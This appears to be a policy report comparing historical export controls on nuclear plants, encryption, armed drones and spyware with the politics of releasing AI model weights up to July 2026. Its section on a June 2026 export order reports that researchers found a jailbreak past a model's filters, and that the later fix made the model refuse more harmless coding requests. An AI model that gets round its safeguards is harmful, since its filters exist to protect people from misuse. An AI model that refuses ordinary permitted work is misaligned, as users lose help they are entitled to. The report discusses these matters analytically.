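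The restrictions were less effective for goods that were small or easy to copy. French engineers are believed to have given Pakistan blueprints for the reprocessing plant, and a West German company passed reactor and reprocessing blueprints to Brazil. Pakistan built its first bombs with enriched uranium instead, using centrifuge designs the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. American and Canadian officials refused to let India buy compressors for a heavy water plant. A West Berlin company, Borsig, applied to supply the same type, and after a four-year dispute the West German government told the Americans that the sale would not go ahead. India had given up on those compressors in 1976 and was making its own. A Czechoslovak company supplied the compressors for another Indian plant.

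Scholars disagree about how well the group worked. Gheorghe calls it "a highly effective suppliers' cartel". Of the ten countries that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990 and one afterwards, while sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. Sarkar calls the American effort a partial success and compares it to whack-a-mole. The two scholars partly measure different things. Gheorghe's trade figures count only complete facilities, while the leaks Sarkar describes mostly involved components and drawings. Both can be right if suppliers stopped selling whole plants and some buyers then assembled what they needed from parts.

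The timing doesn't prove that the cartel caused the slowdown, either. Richard Cleary compared American pressure over Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan and found a mixed record. He attributes countries' decisions about making nuclear fuel more to underlying conditions than to American diplomacy.

### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members could not agree on full-scope safeguards. It resumed after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme and the contribution of West German companies to it. In 1992, after this second shock, the members finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, as Canada had wanted in 1975, and added rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

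In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main condition for exports, as Squassoni (2008) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*. The United States, which had founded the group in response to India's bomb, led the campaign for the exemption because it wanted a nuclear trade agreement with India. Closer relations with India were a large part of the motive, and no rival supplier with looser rules forced the change.

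China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has kept selling reactors to Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards. China says an earlier agreement covers these sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* quotes an Arms Control Association report that disputes this, because other members understood the agreement to cover only two reactors. China has since gone well beyond two. Huang, writing for the association, describes a fifth reactor at Chasma of a newer Chinese design.

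The members did tighten one rule after the Indian exemption, barring countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from buying enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. India could still buy foreign reactors, but not enrichment or reprocessing plants, the kind that had caused the trouble in the 1970s.

### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, and a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In the 1990s American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home but generally had to limit mass-market exports to 40-bit keys, partly so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used his institute's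 computers to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

The rule also affected Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, and that the Clinton administration tried to use export controls to influence what Americans could buy. The administration particularly wanted key recovery, a system that would let the authorities obtain a spare key. This is Bradford's condition in reverse, because when two versions were too expensive to make, companies lowered the domestic product to the export standard.

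American companies said that the rules lost them customers and helped foreign competitors. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson had written SSLeay, a free package for securing web traffic that later became OpenSSL, and anyone abroad could build a commercial product on it. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 546 foreign products.

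A count of products doesn't show how many people used them. The US Commerce Department argued in 2001 that a core group of leading companies still supplied much of the world's encryption, mostly from countries that shared American security interests, so controls could be "very effective". The department was defending its own programme, but its point is a good one. Most people use their browser's default security settings, so the 40-bit limit worked on them for years, though it did little to stop anyone who looked for stronger encryption.

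Export controls on machines let a government decide on each unit. A company that loses its licence to sell reactors has to stop selling them, and the foreign buyer can't make another by copying the first. With encryption software, one copy abroad was enough to supply everybody, and there was no shipment for customs officers to inspect. The mathematics was in published papers, and a small team could turn it into a working program.

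Export law could do little to keep Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an American program for encrypting email, inside the United States. Somebody put it on the internet in 1991 and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later published the source code as printed books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

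The American government loosened its limits on encryption exports in steps. At the end of 1996 it began to allow 56-bit exports for two years if companies committed to key recovery. In December 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, to adopt common limits. But the members kept an exemption for public-domain software, which covered free programs such as SSLeay. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would remove most of the limits, and new rules in January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single review. By October 2000 it was allowing immediate export to the European Union and eight other countries. *Encryption Policy* (2000), an official set of questions and answers, compares this update with new EU rules.

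The university institute that published the 1999 count describes its work as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules, but there were also other pressures for change. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists bills in Congress and free-speech cases in the courts. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated the First Amendment, although the court later agreed to rehear the case. Foreign competition probably had most of its effect through the companies that complained about it and lobbied Congress.

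In 2015, long after the law changed, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted weak, export-grade encryption and that an attacker could make them use it.

### Armed drones for refused buyers

Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest rules apply to Category I systems, which can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of these systems and approve them only in exceptional cases. Large American armed drones such as the Reaper fell into this category because the rules treated reusable unmanned aircraft like single-use missiles.

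China has never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. It says that it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits. Turkey is a member, but its best-selling armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg. Manufacturers in both countries sold smaller aircraft to customers who had wanted American ones, without needing to break the Category I rule.

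According to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), only three countries had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those countries bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to only one country in that period. *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures showing that China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt as the main buyers. Only Pakistan buys many other weapons from China. The other three mostly buy Western arms, so they probably turned to China because the United States would not sell them armed drones.

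Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, used yearly data on countries from 1994 to 2019 to study which ones acquired armed drones. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain armed drones, which the study attributes to China's entry into the market. Other things also changed around 2011, including the wars that followed the Arab uprisings, so comparing the two periods can't fully isolate China's effect. But the purchase records support the explanation, because few of China's customers were democracies.

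Some of the substitutes were poor. Jordan bought Chinese CH-4 drones after the United States refused to sell it armed ones, and by 2019 it was trying to resell them. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that year that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit for use. Turkish drones performed better. After the TB2 helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020, Turkey overtook China in armed drone sales. Turkey has made roughly two thirds of those sales since 2018, according to a 2024 count by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its success in taking customers from China suggests that buyers wanted more than lax conditions.

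American policy loosened over the same years. In 2015 the Obama administration agreed to consider armed drone sales to allies case by case. In 2018 the Trump administration relaxed the process and proposed that the regime exempt slower drones, but the regime works by consensus and other members did not agree. In July 2020 the administration therefore announced that it would interpret the rules on its own and treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted Category II. In September 2025 the second Trump administration said it would review large drones in the same way as crewed aircraft.

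Fairly good evidence suggests that lost sales contributed to the loosening of American limits on drone exports. The first loosening came after Chinese drones had reached the market, and the White House said in 2020 that the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime and hurt American industry. CNAS had already argued that the limits had not significantly slowed the spread of drones because buyers could go to China or Israel, and CNAS (2017) urged the administration to loosen them.

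The United States also had other motives for the change. The Trump administration wanted to sell more arms of every kind, and military planners wanted allies to have equipment that worked with their own. The missile rules also suited drones poorly, which was a reason to change them whatever China did. It is also unclear how many sales the United States lost. Chinese and Turkish drones cost a fraction of the price of a Reaper, so some customers would have bought them even if Washington had approved every request. Lost sales seem to have been a real cause of the change, and officials found them easy to cite, but the evidence doesn't show that they were the main cause.

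The Missile Technology Control Regime remained formally in place and its members never agreed to amend the Category I rule, but the United States, its most powerful member, reinterpreted the rule. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that the spread of drones has made civil wars longer, deadlier and harder to end. An American seller could have attached conditions on use, though buyers might not have kept them.

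### Spyware licences and the NSO blacklisting

Commercial spyware lets a government break into a phone and read its messages, often without the owner touching anything. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Israeli companies need a licence from their defence ministry to export such tools. In *The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon* (2022), the *New York Times* journalists Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported that Israel used these licences to win diplomatic support. They linked sales to Mexico and Panama with those countries' later votes at the United Nations, and sales to Gulf states with the agreements Israel signed with some of them in 2020. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister for most of that period, denied trading spyware for political favours.

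If the report is right, Israel's export controls made the trade more permissive for some buyers. Because the government can refuse a licence, granting one is a valuable favour, and a government that uses licences as favours has a reason to grant them to allies who will abuse the product. Saudi Arabia used Pegasus after agents of its government murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and a second Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, a blacklist that now also includes some Chinese AI companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) says the two companies supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it maliciously. American companies now needed a licence to sell them goods, software or technical help. This mattered because spyware companies depend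 on American computers and software to develop and run their products. Later that month the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that Israel had cut the number of countries its companies could sell cyber tools to from 102 to 37. The timing suggests that the blacklisting moved Israel's rules closer to American preferences within a few weeks.

Vendors found several ways around the pressure. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, studied 49 spyware vendors active between 1992 and 2023 and found that they regularly changed their names and moved between jurisdictions. Candiru has used several corporate names, including Saito Tech. The Atlantic Council's *Markets Matter* (2024) describes Intellexa, a group of companies spread over several countries. Its founder, the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, moved his operations from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police investigated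 his surveillance van. The US government later put Intellexa on the Entity List as well and imposed financial sanctions on Dilian.

American investors also kept buying stakes in spyware companies. An Entity List entry restricts sales to a company but not ownership of it. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* (2025) reports 31 American investors in the industry, up from 11 in 2023, though some of the increase may reflect better records. One of these investors, Integrity Partners, invested in Saito Tech while the company was on the list. In October 2025, NSO confirmed that an American investment group had taken control of the company.

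American policy on spyware was also inconsistent. A 2023 executive order barred federal agencies from using spyware that posed security or human rights risks, but in 2025 the immigration enforcement agency revived a contract with Paragon, another Israeli-founded vendor. France and Britain have led talks on common principles since 2024, but the principles are voluntary, and many participating governments are potential spyware customers.

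A stolen copy of Pegasus would quickly lose much of its value because it relies on flaws in phone software that Apple and Google keep finding and fixing. Its vendor, NSO, has to keep supplying new ways to break into phones, and it can cut a customer off. Phone makers have therefore restricted the spyware industry in ways that export officials could not. In 2025 WhatsApp, whose service NSO had used to attack phones, won a court order forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp users again.

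### Why some restrictions held better than others

| | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Shared fear | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Few, mostly in one group | Low for plants, high for designs | Strong after 1974 and 1991 | Urenco partners' vetoes |
| Encryption | Hundreds of companies in at least 35 countries | Almost total | Weak | None once a program was public |
| Armed drones | Few at first, then several | Low, but many countries could build their own | Weak | Some imported parts |
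| Spyware | Dozens of vendors | Low, because flaws expire | Mixed, since governments are buyers | American technology and phone makers |

The number of suppliers matters partly because an agreement to restrict exports needs the consent of every supplier who could undermine it. Seven governments could meet in London and represent nearly all the serious sellers of nuclear plants, but no comparable meeting could have included everyone who wrote encryption software. Having few suppliers does not guarantee restraint, though, because one willing seller can be enough to spread a technology, as when China alone supplied most of the new owners of armed drones.

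Shared fear seems to explain more. The nuclear suppliers competed commercially and came from both sides of the Cold War, but none of them wanted more countries to have the bomb, though France and West Germany worried less about this than the United States did. Governments that sold drones did not expect their customers to use them against the seller. Encryption divided governments further, because American intelligence agencies saw a danger in technology that also protected foreign citizens and banks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules after India's test and again after the discoveries in Iraq, which suggests that suppliers respond much more to visible accidents and betrayals than to forecasts.

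A chokepoint can work without general agreement. Dutch and British vetoes kept centrifuges out of the Brazilian sale although West Germany wanted to include them. But a chokepoint over parts can stop working when buyers find or make substitutes. After Canada stopped supplying the TB2 drone's targeting cameras in 2020 and 2021, the manufacturer, Baykar, switched to a Turkish one. India had likewise learned to make the compressors it could not import.

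Deciding by consensus also weakens supplier groups. Consensus brought France into the nuclear group but then gave it a veto over the rules. In the missile regime, consensus stopped the United States from changing a rule that no longer suited it, so the United States reinterpreted the rule alone. A group is only as strict as its members want to be at the time, and suppliers outside it can sell what its members withhold.

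Open-weight AI models are hard to make, like nuclear plants, and easy to copy, like encryption software. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest ones, so an agreement among them is at least conceivable, though each company can still decide to sell access, as France sold reprocessing technology. But if one company publishes a dangerous model's weights, they become available to everyone at once. A nuclear supplier that acted against its allies' wishes in 1975 still needed several years to build each plant, which gave those allies time to object.

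## How releasing model weights became foreign policy, 2022 to July 2026

Before 2025, companies and research institutes generally decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights, and governments found out afterwards. Stability AI, a London start-up, published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Its competitor, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was a hosted model with filters and a waiting list. Stable Diffusion also had a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off by changing a few lines of code. A month later Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from California, asked the White House to act against such releases and mentioned export controls as one option.

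In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan. That July Meta released Llama 2 openly, free for commercial use by all but the largest companies.

The first of these releases with government backing came from the United Arab Emirates, where the Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the Abu Dhabi government, published Falcon 40B in May 2023. The release won Abu Dhabi attention as a place that could train a leading open model. The institute first asked commercial users for 10% of their revenue above $1 million, then dropped the royalty within days and adopted the Apache 2.0 licence. The change doesn't show whether looser terms attract users, because the model was too new to have a record of earlier use for comparison.

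Mistral, a French start-up, published its first model in September 2023 under Apache 2.0 and said that it had no moderation mechanisms. Two months later France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, after Mistral had lobbied against the rules. The final law exempted open models from some duties unless they posed a "systemic risk".

American companies were also beginning to describe open release as serving the national interest. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that closing Meta's models would mostly disadvantage the United States and its allies, because China could steal the models anyway. That November, days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its general ban on military uses of the model.

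### A licence for closed weights only

The United States first tried to put model weights under export control in the Biden administration's last full week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips but also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The bureau argued that such models could support cyberattacks, enable mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

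According to *The Parting Blow*, ArentFox Schiff's legal guide to the rule, the control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. The bureau would normally approve exports to 17 listed partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them elsewhere. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) extended the control to weights that anyone trained abroad on controlled American chips. Under an exception, companies from the United States and the listed partners could keep weights in a data centre in a country such as Brazil if the site met security standards. People abroad could still have used the models as hosted services.

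Published weights were exempt because American export law does not cover published software and technology. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a company published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, no closed model trained with fewer would need a licence, whichever country the published model came from. This relative threshold, written into law, rested on the foreign availability argument.

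The threshold measured the computation used in training, not what a model could do. DeepSeek was training strong models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a very capable Chinese release might not have changed the threshold. An American company could then have needed a licence to send its closed weights to India while Indian companies downloaded a comparable Chinese model. Under the rule, a developer could also avoid the licence by publishing its weights, even though published weights are harder to control than closed ones.

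None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected to the burden on companies and the treatment of dozens of countries as second-tier partners, but gave no reason specific to weights. The bureau promised a replacement, but according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), none had appeared by August 2026.

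### What DeepSeek's R1 changed

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, five days after the American rule appeared in the Federal Register. The model nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, which was available only as a hosted service. American technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion in a day.

Part of the shock came from reports of how little DeepSeek had spent. The company later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that covered only the last stage, which taught an existing model to reason. DeepSeek had spent about $6 million training the underlying model, and neither figure includes the cost of staff or failed experiments.

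In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) find no evidence that the Chinese state had a role in the breakthrough. They think enthusiasm abroad made officials less inclined to restrict open-weight releases, and that Beijing then began to treat them as a tool of influence. They infer this from the government's later actions, but the order of events is consistent with it.

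R1's effect on Chinese companies is better documented. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had kept its main model closed in 2024. Its director of product strategy, Li Zixuan, said in 2025 that R1 changed the leadership's mind because it showed a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosted access. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said his AI team cancelled their holidays after DeepSeek's breakthrough and slept at the office until they had a competitive model.

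Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in March 2024 that it would probably be irrational for a company with the leading model to publish it, and that laggards might do so to stir things up. Moonshot published its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. Asked soon afterwards whether the company had done so out of belief or as a market tactic, Yang said it was both.

### Why Chinese developers give their models away

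The most common explanation for China's open-weight releases is that the country is short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for the four biggest American technology companies and at under $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents. Publishing a model's weights lets developers elsewhere improve it and foreign users run it on their own hardware. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes this in *A view from DC* as placing the computing costs on the client countries.

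Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that a shortage of computing power drives open release. Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company and publishes the most models, while several poorer start-ups kept theirs closed until competition forced them to open up. Meta, which faced no export controls, published its models. Chinese cloud companies have also had idle capacity.

Some companies that have the chips to serve customers prefer to charge for their models. ByteDance, one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back the weights of Qwen 3 Max, the strongest of its Qwen3 models, to sell access to it. A shortage of chips probably makes releasing weights less costly, since a company without the chips to serve customers worldwide loses few foreign sales by doing so. But it doesn't explain why a company with plenty of chips would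 release its weights.

Support for Chinese chips is a second motive. When DeepSeek publishes a model, Huawei and other chipmakers can adapt their software to run it well. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of domestic chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their hardware the day it was released. Liang thinks Chinese products are quickly reducing the advantage of CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use, although he estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip.

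The chip motive can't fully explain why DeepSeek publishes its weights either, because it could share them privately with Chinese chipmakers. Publication helps those chipmakers more if foreign users then choose Chinese chips because the models run well on them, and few have done so yet. Sharma notes that adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days.

Chinese companies also publish weights because foreign users don't trust Chinese-hosted services with their data. Li said that Zhipu had to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack this reason to publish, which has little to do with how often a model refuses requests.

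The other commercial reasons for releasing weights are common in the software industry. Tsai has said that open models raise demand for computing, which Alibaba sells, and Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that growth to developers who build on Qwen, though demand for AI computing was growing nearly everywhere. Free models also make it harder for American rivals to charge high prices. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that distillation makes it cheaper to give a model away, because the company avoids some of the research costs.

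A company can publish a model and still control some of its commercial use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, which Moonshot uses to collect revenue.

Some Chinese scholars hope that the models will also spread Chinese rules. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, calls this "using technology to carry rules". In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, he argues that countries that adopt open Chinese models as a public good will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He considers this more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Zhang and Xu also observe that American law treats weights on sites such as Hugging Face as published, so Washington would find it hard to stop their spread.

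Nuclear suppliers also used technology to spread rules, but buyers had to accept inspections before they could get a reactor. A developer has no such leverage over people who download its model, least of all under the MIT licence. A ministry that downloads a Chinese model can keep it forever, so if Zhang's mechanism works, it probably works through what users need later, such as new versions, compatible chips, training and cloud services. Sharma makes a similar argument about dependence.

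### State direction and company choice

Chinese officials encourage open release. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 called for helping developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model. Open weights also fit Chinese security thinking, because ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on classified data and no supplier can cut them off.

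The companies' behaviour suggests that they decide for themselves whether to release weights. ByteDance could hardly have kept Doubao closed if Beijing had ordered open release. Alibaba also appears to have had a choice, since in January 2026 its technical staff reportedly wanted to publish weights in full while its managers cared more about revenue from hosted models. Cheung and Wang say this dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer.

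Before July 2026, Beijing contributed mainly by allowing the releases. It already required companies to register models before offering them to the Chinese public, and it could have stopped them from publishing weights abroad. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, said he was surprised that it still allowed the release of a model as capable as Kimi K3. Officials had begun to discuss limits with the companies.

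### The American export package

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open weights for explicitly geopolitical reasons. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, giving them "geostrategic value", and that America needs leading open models "founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) found this support unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

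President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". This is close to Zhang's idea, although the order came almost a year before Zhang's article. It told the Commerce Department to find groups of companies that could sell complete AI systems abroad, and other agencies to support them with loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. West Germany had used cheap credit in much the same way to sell reactors to Brazil.

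The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a group of companies to offer a package of hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. The lead company must be American. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States. No member or subcontractor may come from, or belong to, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

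The rules for models are slightly looser than those for companies. A model's owner must normally be at least 51% American, but a group can include a foreign open-weight model if an American company handles its deployment, security and support. An American company could therefore build a package around a Mistral model, but not around Qwen or DeepSeek.

Security in this programme mainly means protecting the system and its data. The call refers applicants to American cybersecurity standards and requests information about end users and end uses that export-control law may cover. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes the action plan's similar goal of deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". None of the criteria for choosing packages mentions how a model should respond to dangerous requests, so an applicant with a well-protected data centre could satisfy them whether its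 model refuses very little or a great deal.

In return, the government promises to promote the chosen packages, prioritise their export licences and refer them to public lenders, but it guarantees neither licences nor finance. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications when the application period closed. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Politico reported that many of the largest AI companies still doubted this help would raise their foreign sales much. Sharma thinks the programme exists more on paper than in practice and that American companies are selling the kind of dependence many governments want to escape.

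### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the same Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two of the country's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong filters for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government notice of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

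On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters (a jailbreak). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

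The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. As with export-grade encryption in the 1990s, a rule aimed at foreigners also affected Americans.

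The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled a cyber weapon to operate and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. Anthropic called it a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor software flaws. The company, which had an obvious interest in the result, later found in tests that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who also thought the government's response was disproportionate and said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

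If other models can do the same things, blocking this jailbreak denied an attacker very little, since the attacker could almost certainly find a substitute that was nearly as good. But officials feared what the model might do if its filters failed more broadly. One told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, so a foreign user would have had no equal substitute. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told lawmakers the order was based on the government's own risk assessment, not on a phone call. The letter to Anthropic contained no details, which made the claim hard to check.

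The legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies the order as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the provisions cited applies to military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreign national. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and users of a hosted model never receive the weights. Even the rule withdrawn in 2025 would not have covered such users. A customer sued on 23 June.

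The government eased the order on 26 June by letting more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

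Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The export order had therefore made Fable 5 stricter for all its users, in the United States and abroad. Anthropic also promised the government earlier pre-release access to powerful new models and their safeguards. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

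Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off their access to a hosted American model within hours. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. American executives told Politico that the order might undercut the export programme's sales pitch. Buyers who worried about losing access had a reason to prefer downloadable models even if they had no objection to Anthropic's filters.

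### Kimi K3 and the Shanghai organization

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, just over two weeks after the American controls ended, and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and ranked close to the best American models in several tests.

The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the day after the launch. Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time and presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. China promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which listeners could easily take as a reference to the United States.

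Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. China had to arrange each of the bank's loans, but WAICO's members could download Chinese models before the organization existed. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the models and the organization support each other, because few governments would listen to Beijing's ideas about AI rules if Chinese companies had nothing impressive to offer. Moonshot had its own reasons to launch on the eve of China's leading AI conference, so the timing is weak evidence of coordination with the state.

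Being able to download K3 for free also doesn't mean every member country can run it. At one byte per weight, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory to hold one copy, or about 15 AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. A ministry could afford that for its own staff, but a service for a whole country would need far more. Many members will probably use the model through a cloud company, possibly a Chinese or American one, and so depend on a provider again.

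### Weaker safeguards as an aim or a by-product

Neither government has said it wants to export models with weaker safeguards. In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure. The best-supported Chinese motives are trust, commercial gain and national influence, and none requires a model that helps with dangerous requests.

Much of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models is that the supplier does not control them. Malaysia has described them as "something you can control". But if no foreign company can switch a model off, none can switch it off to stop misuse either. Chinese developers offer this independence deliberately, and weaker protection against misuse comes with it. Whether they also train their models to refuse less than their rivals do is a separate question.

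By July 2026 Beijing was considering holding back its most capable models, which suggests that it did not value weak safeguards for their own sake. Its officials seem to have accepted the risk while they thought it was small. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models.

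American policy is harder to explain by a single motive. The government demanded tighter filters from Anthropic in June 2026, but its export programme did not require models to refuse any requests. Besides promoting exports, Executive Order 14320 instructed the secretary of state to support "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries and to examine foreign regulations that might make American products less competitive. The order doesn't mention safety rules, but a foreign law that required extra testing of an American model could easily fall under that review.

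## Tests of exported models' safeguards, 2025 to 2026

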